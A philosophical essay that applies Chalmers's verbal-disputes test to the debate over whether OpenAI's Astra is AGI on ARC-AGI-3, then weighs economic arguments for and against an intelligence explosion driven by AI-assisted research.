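In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people notice the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

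People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, where this new disagreement isn't about words.
3. Check that the new disagreement is part of the old one. If both sides came to accept the new sentence, they should then agree that the original claim was true. If both rejected it, they should agree that the original claim was false.
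4. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Some disagreements remain even when the parties stop using the disputed word. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife, whereas people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find anything else to disagree about.

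Some arguments about AGI are about definitions, like the argument over whether Pluto is a planet. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. The researcher may be predicting when a system with certain abilities will exist in a laboratory, while the economist may be predicting when such systems will have changed the labour market. Both could be right, since new technologies can take a long time to spread. When American factories adopted electricity, manufacturing productivity took another two to four decades to rise.

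The test has an exception for basic words. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would stop people from arguing about ethics, but it wouldn't show that they agreed. "Conscious" may be similarly basic. Without "conscious", "feel", "understand" and every near-synonym, Searle and a functionalist might be unable to state their disagreement, but they would still disagree.

### The argument about Astra without the word "AGI"

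*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes turn-based games in which a player must explore an unfamiliar, abstract environment and work out the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A system that needs fewer actions has learned the level from less experience.

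A model also needs software, called a harness, to show it the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

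Many news reports compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

We can find out what OpenAI and ARC Prize could still disagree about by describing their positions without the words "AGI", "intelligence" and "human-level". They don't seem to disagree about how well Astra played. ARC Prize published both scores itself, and found that with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In its launch announcement, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, describing a "meaningful step change" in how well a model handles new environments and how efficiently it learns.

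OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the more useful score. OpenAI argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness was holding its models back. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

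Much of this disagreement is about what to count as the system. A human player remembers her own reasoning from one move to the next, so you could say the adapter gives Astra only what every person already has. You could also say the adapter is a tool, and the human players had no tools. Someone who knows both scores and how each harness works learns nothing new about Astra by choosing either description. Whether the same kind of software will be enough for tasks that last for months is still an open factual question. The harness hardly matters for Good's argument, because a model that needs extra software to design its successor would still have designed it.

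The two organisations may also mean different things by AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work. Chalmers recommends replacing a disputed word with a separate term for each side's meaning, which here could be "learning-AGI" and "work-AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". If he meant learning-AGI and OpenAI meant work-AGI, both could be right.

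But OpenAI's main evidence was a test of learning. If it thinks the games show that Astra could learn almost any skill, it disagrees with ARC Prize about what Astra can learn. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them. Someone could test this by giving Astra unfamiliar work without fixed rules and comparing its performance with that of people who are also new to the work.

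The evidence for work-AGI is mixed. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models, found Astra clearly better than its predecessor at long office tasks but worse, by about the same amount, on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Astra also did worse on banking support and scientific programming.

Some people will still want to know whether Astra is really AGI. Chalmers would say that nothing more about the world depends on the answer, unless something depends on the word itself. A contract can depend on the word. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, so lawyers might have to decide what counts as AGI even if every engineer agreed about what the system could do. A law that took effect when somebody built AGI would create the same problem.

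### Four definitions and what each counts as success

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so better evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about another. Four well-known approaches show how much the definitions can differ.

The most abstract is a universal measure of intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments:

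Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a person or a machine, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- Σ means that you add up the results for all the environments.

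Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. If one game needs a 10-bit program and another a 20-bit one, the simpler game counts 1,024 times as much, so an agent that plays it perfectly and fails completely at the other gets a far higher score than an agent that does the reverse.

This measure is purely behavioural and doesn't favour human skills. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The program lengths also depend on the programming language, so choosing a different language can change which agent scores higher. The measure doesn't define a "human-level" score either, so you would first have to calculate a person's score.

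In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapted psychological tests to measure ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. The models knew a great deal but were very poor at storing long-term memories, and their knowledge can't make up for that under this definition.

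The ten areas come from a theory that psychologists developed before anyone was arguing about AGI, which makes it harder to choose areas that favour a particular machine. However, Aguilera Briones warns that a test of human memory may measure something else in a machine, depending on its instructions and tools. Eden also argues that ordinary IQ scores would become meaningless for minds far beyond ours, so the approach would be little help in tracking an intelligence explosion.

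Economic definitions are based on the work a machine can do. Some forecasters ask when AI could automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use it. This measures something that societies care about, but Aguilera Briones points out that a machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind. It is also hard to know whether a machine could do a job until someone has tried using it for that job.

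François Chollet, another co-founder of ARC Prize, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Suppose two people become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand. On Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. A program that beats them both after playing itself millions of times might be less intelligent than either.

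| Definition | What counts as success | A system that would fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal measure | High rewards across all computable environments | One that does well in only a few environments | Nobody can calculate the score exactly. |
| Psychometric profile | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten areas | One that knows everything in the library but can't remember yesterday | GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025. |
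| Economic performance | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | One that learns games quickly but is too unreliable to employ | Astra got better at some kinds of work and worse at others. |
| Efficient learning | Learning any skill a person can, from as little experience | One that needs a million practice games | Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but the games cover only some skills. |

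People can easily combine parts of these definitions without noticing. Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Well-educated adult" sounds like the psychometric definition, which requires a match in every area. But "many" is a much lower standard, and it lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks. Only a definition based on performance at chosen tasks supported the claim. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so Astra's results might now change the verdict on efficient learning.

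### Which humans

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because people vary in education, culture and access to tools. It adds that humans aren't general problem-solvers, because their abilities suit a fairly narrow range of tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that human-level intelligence is not a single threshold, and that good test results are necessary but not sufficient evidence of AGI.

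These objections are strong against treating human level as a natural boundary that a machine will one day cross, but weaker against someone who says which humans and which tasks they mean. ARC Prize did this with its baseline. If it had used the fastest player instead of the median, Astra would have beaten the baseline less often. A reader who knows how ARC Prize chose the baseline can decide whether it suits their purpose.

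A functionalist and a biological naturalist could both accept such a baseline. They would disagree again only if someone used the result to argue that Astra has a "mind". Bruiger (2018) notes in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that this word can refer either to what a system does or to what it experiences.

### Which predictions about machines have failed

Before releasing the games, ARC Prize wrongly predicted that even an AI that solved them would need more actions than people did. With the adapter, Astra used about half as many actions as the baseline on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

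Others have underestimated how quickly machines would improve on tests of knowledge. When researchers introduced MMLU, a difficult exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and that many leading models now score so similarly that the exam barely distinguishes them. Dreyfus's doubts about systems without bodies have also proved wrong for language.

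If OpenAI is right that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, this would also be evidence against the view that machines can never do original mathematics. It would not refute Lucas and Penrose, who never said that machines couldn't prove anything new.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues still supports the doubt that machines can do open-ended research without help, although it used models older than Astra. Results from on-screen games also can't refute Dreyfus's view that physical skill depends on having a body.

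Some famous denials of machine intelligence, such as Jefferson's remark about sonnets and Searle's Chinese Room, were not predictions about how machines would behave. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar view, on which an AI could pass every performance test for AGI and still only simulate intelligence if it had no subjective experience. An AI's performance on tests or in conversation therefore can't count for or against this view.

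### Moving the goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic says that a machine will be intelligent when it can do some task. When a machine does it, the sceptic decides that the task didn't require intelligence and chooses a harder one. If this can go on forever, the sceptic's view can't be refuted.

Sceptics reply that the old tests were poor proxies for ability, useful only until someone found another way to pass. A chemistry exam doesn't show whether a student understands chemistry if the student has already seen the answers. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. Companies can also train models to do well on a particular kind of test, and the models may then do much worse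 at similar tasks in a different format.

Both sides can be right, because a test can be a poor proxy for intelligence and a sceptic may notice this only when a machine passes it. It would help to ask when and why the sceptic changed the standard. Aguilera Briones treats a revision as legitimate if whoever makes it justifies it in public and others can hold them to account. On this view, ARC Prize behaved well when it replaced the first version of its puzzles with a harder one, because it announced and explained the change, although scores on the two versions were not comparable.

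The same is true of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent this caveat after seeing Astra's results. But it has already begun to think about a successor, and it could keep introducing harder tests indefinitely. ARC Prize could avoid this by saying what would end the series. For example, it could agree to call a system AGI if several years of trying produced no new test that ordinary people pass easily and the system fails.

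People who think AGI has arrived can also shift the standard in their favour by choosing an easier test or reporting the most favourable result. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it. Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation. He said scores often change in the last hours before a launch because engineers are still adjusting the model and the software around it. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

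This would be a good rule for sceptics too. Someone who says today that Astra isn't AGI because it hasn't done original research should also say what research would be enough and who would judge it.

### Whether the field lacks shared standards

Sarma and colleagues suggest a deeper reason why these arguments continue, which is that the field may resemble what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state. Researchers in such a state share no standards for what counts as evidence, which questions to ask or how to interpret what they observe. If so, more data might not settle their disputes, and they may have to wait for an idea that changes how everyone sees the question. Many disagreements about AGI would then be deep in Fogelin's sense.

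In 2023 a group of researchers claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones writes that people largely agreed about what the model had done, but not about whether it amounted to general intelligence. Krakauer finds that replies to the claim split much as psychologists had earlier split over whether human general intelligence is real or only a pattern in test scores.

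OpenAI and ARC Prize must share some standards, because they accepted the same scores and ARC Prize gave up an expectation when the results contradicted it. But the field lacks an agreed way to get from a test score to a conclusion about abilities outside the test. Researchers can work on this by checking whether systems with higher scores also do better at real work. Evidence can't settle which abilities matter most, since that is partly a question of values, but people can measure each ability without settling it.

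Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters say exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities instead of waiting for a single threshold. They give the example of a system that exceeds people in 80 per cent of domains, which could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on how hard the remaining 20 per cent are. Unlike an overall score of 80, a record of progress in each domain would show which abilities were still missing.

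This advice is sensible, but with ten measures to choose from, an enthusiast can point to the three that are rising fastest and a sceptic to the three that have hardly moved. A government could also watch all ten for years without deciding to act. It would do better to choose the measure for each decision in advance and say what result would lead it to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues propose two such triggers: AI systems that on their own complete software projects lasting several weeks, and ones that automate more than half of AI research.

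The share of AI research that machines do is the more useful of these for a debate about the singularity, because it is closer to the ability that Good's argument requires. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves. Kurzweil and Searle could both accept the result of such a test, even if they never agreed to call the machine intelligent.

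## Whether an intelligence explosion depends on the nature of mind or on returns to research

If a test showed that machines were doing most AI research, two people who had always thought human-level machines possible could still disagree about what would happen next. One might expect superintelligence within a few years, and the other a modest improvement followed by a long plateau. They would disagree about the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

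Chalmers needs this thesis for the last of his three premises. In his reply to commentators, he wrote that the success of his arguments "may turn largely on" it and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences.

He also reported a parody of Good's argument, which a teacher had put to him at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but a teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains limit how much any pupil can learn. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. That is mostly a question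 about research, and you could answer it without knowing whether machines understand anything.

### How quickly the gains shrink

There are many possibilities between gains of 10 per cent in every generation, which keep compounding, and gains that halve each time, which soon level off. In the table below, the first gain is always 10 per cent and each later gain is smaller than the one before by a fixed proportion.

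| Shrinkage from one gain to the next | Generations needed to reach 100 times the start | Where intelligence levels off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | It doesn't |
| 1% | 65 | About 17,000 times the start |
| 2% | 144 | About 130 times the start |
| 10% | Never gets there | About 2.7 times the start |
| 50% | Never gets there | About 1.2 times the start |

Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out superintelligence. The result depends on how fast returns diminish, and a small difference in that rate changes it enormously. The time required also depends on the length of a generation. Sixty-five generations would take less than six years at one a month, but 130 years at one every two years.

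As Chalmers pointed out, these numbers also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Nobody has a natural unit for it, so one person could describe a series of machines as an explosion while another describes the same series as steady progress.

### McDermott's objections

When Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains reach a limit, Chalmers answered that his own argument stipulates a minimum gain at each step. This answers the logical objection, but as Chalmers acknowledged, a critic can still doubt that machines will keep making gains that large.

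McDermott also attacked Chalmers's second premise, which relies on extendible methods, meaning methods that are easily improved. The title of McDermott (2012) states that there are no such methods unless P = NP. P = NP is the claim that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists think this is false, because for many problems the time needed to find a perfect solution seems to grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

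The objection wrongly assumes that a self-improving machine must solve the hardest problems exactly. Companies plan delivery routes and lay out chips every day without a fast way to find the perfect answer, because a good answer is enough. A machine could likewise be far better than people at designing AI without finding perfect answers. Chalmers also replied that his argument requires extendible methods only to get slightly beyond human level. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods.

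Chalmers added that speed and numbers might make up for a limit on intelligence. He thought a system that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its ideas were no cleverer than the scientists'. But such a system would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person, and physical experiments would not speed up to match. The example shows that superintelligence need not require cleverer algorithms, but it gives no reason to think anyone could build hardware that fast.

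### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against the growth that a singularity requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts only that they would then improve quickly for long enough to leave us far behind.

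Thorstad begins with how much growth an intelligence explosion would take. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of such fast growth needs unusually good evidence, because fast growth often slows down. A famous 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

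He then gives four reasons to expect AI to slow down as well:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- One slow part can hold up the whole process. If you can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster.
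- Physical limits get in the way. The best chips already use transistors only about ten atoms wide, and new factories cost billions of dollars.
- Better hardware brings much smaller gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains.

The last of these is subject to Chalmers's problem about scales. Thorstad measures chess and Go with Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is the correct one, so "linear" progress at chess does not show that intelligence grows slowly. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks his opponents to name a measure and explain why gains on it should help machines design better machines.

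Thorstad also argues persuasively against Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers notes that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing's work led to a computer and an average person's leads to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the pattern will continue through many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

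### What the growth of research effort changes

As Thorstad himself says, his point that ideas get harder to find concerns a fixed amount of research effort and is compatible with machines having advantages as researchers. If ideas become twice as hard to find while machines supply four times as much effort, progress speeds up. The semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by spending far more on labour and equipment. The supply of researchers and money grows slowly, but a developer with a better AI model can use it for research immediately.

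The strongest recent case for an explosion takes this race between effort and difficulty as its starting point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce it to a loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable without any more chips.
2. More capable systems add to the research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

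They ask whether AI systems could keep speeding up their own progress without more people or computing power, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability becoming infinite in a finite time. I. J. Good's use of the term lies between the two.

The answer depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. To get self-sustaining acceleration, you multiply these three and the result has to be more than 1:

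- The return to research. This is how much growth in algorithmic efficiency you get for a given growth in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If it is 1, you have to double the effort each time efficiency doubles just to keep the same rate of growth.
- The effect of capability on research effort.
- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.

This approach also deals with part of the problem about scales. If you measure capability in units half the size, each unit adds half as much to research effort, but a better algorithm brings twice as many units, so the product stays the same. The choice of scale matters only when someone asks whether the resulting machine counts as superintelligent.

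Returns can diminish on every idea in the loop while the product of its elasticities is still more than 1, which counters Thorstad's claim that diminishing returns make an explosion unlikely. But he could rightly reply, and Cunningham and colleagues agree, that the elasticities may fall as progress continues, so a product above 1 today may not stay there.

Estimates of the return to research are also uncertain. *Rebooting the singularity* gave it as 1.51 for linear programming, a family of methods for finding the best way to allocate limited resources. A reader pointed out that the table it cited seemed to give a median of 1.077 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The published text had the lower end as 0.082. The author agreed that both the median and the lower end needed correcting. The corrected interval still includes values above and below 1.

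### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return to research about 1. They used the relationship between computing power and index scores to estimate the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

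They had almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated the smallest effect that would let research effort keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They found that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive, so that the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort.

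They then roughly estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by less than half, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and chips. To average 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

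This supports the sceptics for now, and it comes from a team whose lead author works at METR, which has disagreed with Ramez Naam about whether AI research is speeding up. The two METR positions are compatible. AI could be causing most of a current acceleration while developers are also buying more chips, yet be unable to sustain that acceleration on its own.

### How easily the estimate changes

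The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Engineering is also only part of research, so even an accurate figure for engineers could overstate the effect on research as a whole.

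Other changes push the estimate towards an explosion. An average over two years can hide a recent rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the last four points would each have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, so their model allows for self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

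The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they list for recent models range from 2.5 times to ten times. With everything else in their formula unchanged, the threshold would be about 18 per cent a point at 2.5 times and about 7 at ten times. If the threshold were 7, their estimate of 9 per cent would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. I would therefore use their result to identify what we need to measure to tell how close we are to an explosion, rather than treat it as a measurement of how close we are.

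### What the companies report

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies publish other figures instead, all self-reported.

Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because a model can write long programs where a careful engineer would write short ones. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This comparison is a better measure of research progress than lines of code, but making a single good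 decision is easier than running a project for months.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company probably considers this coding useful, but the figure does not measure research output. The share could also still be small if it started out tiny.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a loop of self-improvement can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, without any single program rewriting itself. It also argues that greater use of AI in research doesn't establish that each round of improvements makes the next easier. None of the company figures shows this. A company could test it by giving similar research teams successive models and comparing how much progress they made with the same staff and computing power.

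Forecasts also differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system might still not start an intelligence explosion, because each successor could be a smaller improvement than the one before.

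### Spurts, bottlenecks and money

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation at all, training would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It is Thorstad's bottleneck, preceded by a period of rapid change.

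Such a spurt might still be what the twenty-two researchers warned about in September, since years of technical progress could happen within months without leading to superintelligence. Thorstad's argument is much less reassuring about a spurt than about an explosion. He allows that research may still get "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge" despite diminishing returns, and a government might find even that much progress hard to manage.

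An acceleration could also be narrow. Computers can check quickly whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve rapidly at optimising algorithms while remaining mediocre at work that is hard to check. Chalmers allowed for this when he separated a self-amplifying ability from the abilities people care about. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were similarly uneven, and were far better at engineering than at research judgement.

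Revenue from better models could strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data, which produce still better models. Progress could then accelerate even if better algorithms were not enough on their own. But a data centre takes longer to build than a program takes to copy, and it can face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

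Even fully automated research might have to wait for results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report by Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, on how limits to working in parallel could delay a singularity. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, even a million AI researchers would have to run them in sequence.

### The view of mind that would still matter

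A functionalist and a follower of Searle could use this evidence in the same way. Suppose next year's data showed that each point on the capabilities index made research 20 per cent more productive. The functionalist might say that machines had become better thinkers, while Searle's follower might say they had become better at manipulating symbols they don't understand. Both should raise their estimate of the probability of an explosion, and by the same amount if they agreed about everything else. A functionalist could also agree with Thorstad that ideas will run out, and a follower of Searle could expect superhuman output within a decade.

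A view of mind would still matter if it implied that machines can never have some ability that research needs. Lucas's or Penrose's view would imply this if progress in AI required mathematical insight that no algorithm can provide. A version of Dreyfus's view that says good research judgement depends on a human life and body would also imply it. Human labour would then become a permanent bottleneck in Cunningham and colleagues' model, however capable machines were at everything else.

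How much this would matter depends on how much of the research people would have to do. Suppose a project takes 100 days, machines can cut the time for everything except the human part to almost nothing, and the number of human researchers stays the same. Research can then become at most ten times faster if the human part takes ten days, but up to a hundred times faster if it takes one day, enough to fit a century of work into a year. Someone who holds this view therefore has to say which ability machines lack and how often researchers use it.

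Both sides can explain present failures. When reviewers reject an AI agent's paper, a functionalist can expect the next model to do better, and a follower of Penrose can say that the agent lacked something no program will ever have. Their predictions should differ over several generations of models. If people's share of the work keeps shrinking, the claim that machines can't do it becomes harder to defend. If it stops shrinking, that could support the claim, but a shortage of data or computing power might also explain it. Researchers would need to check whether the remaining work is what the theory said machines couldn't do.
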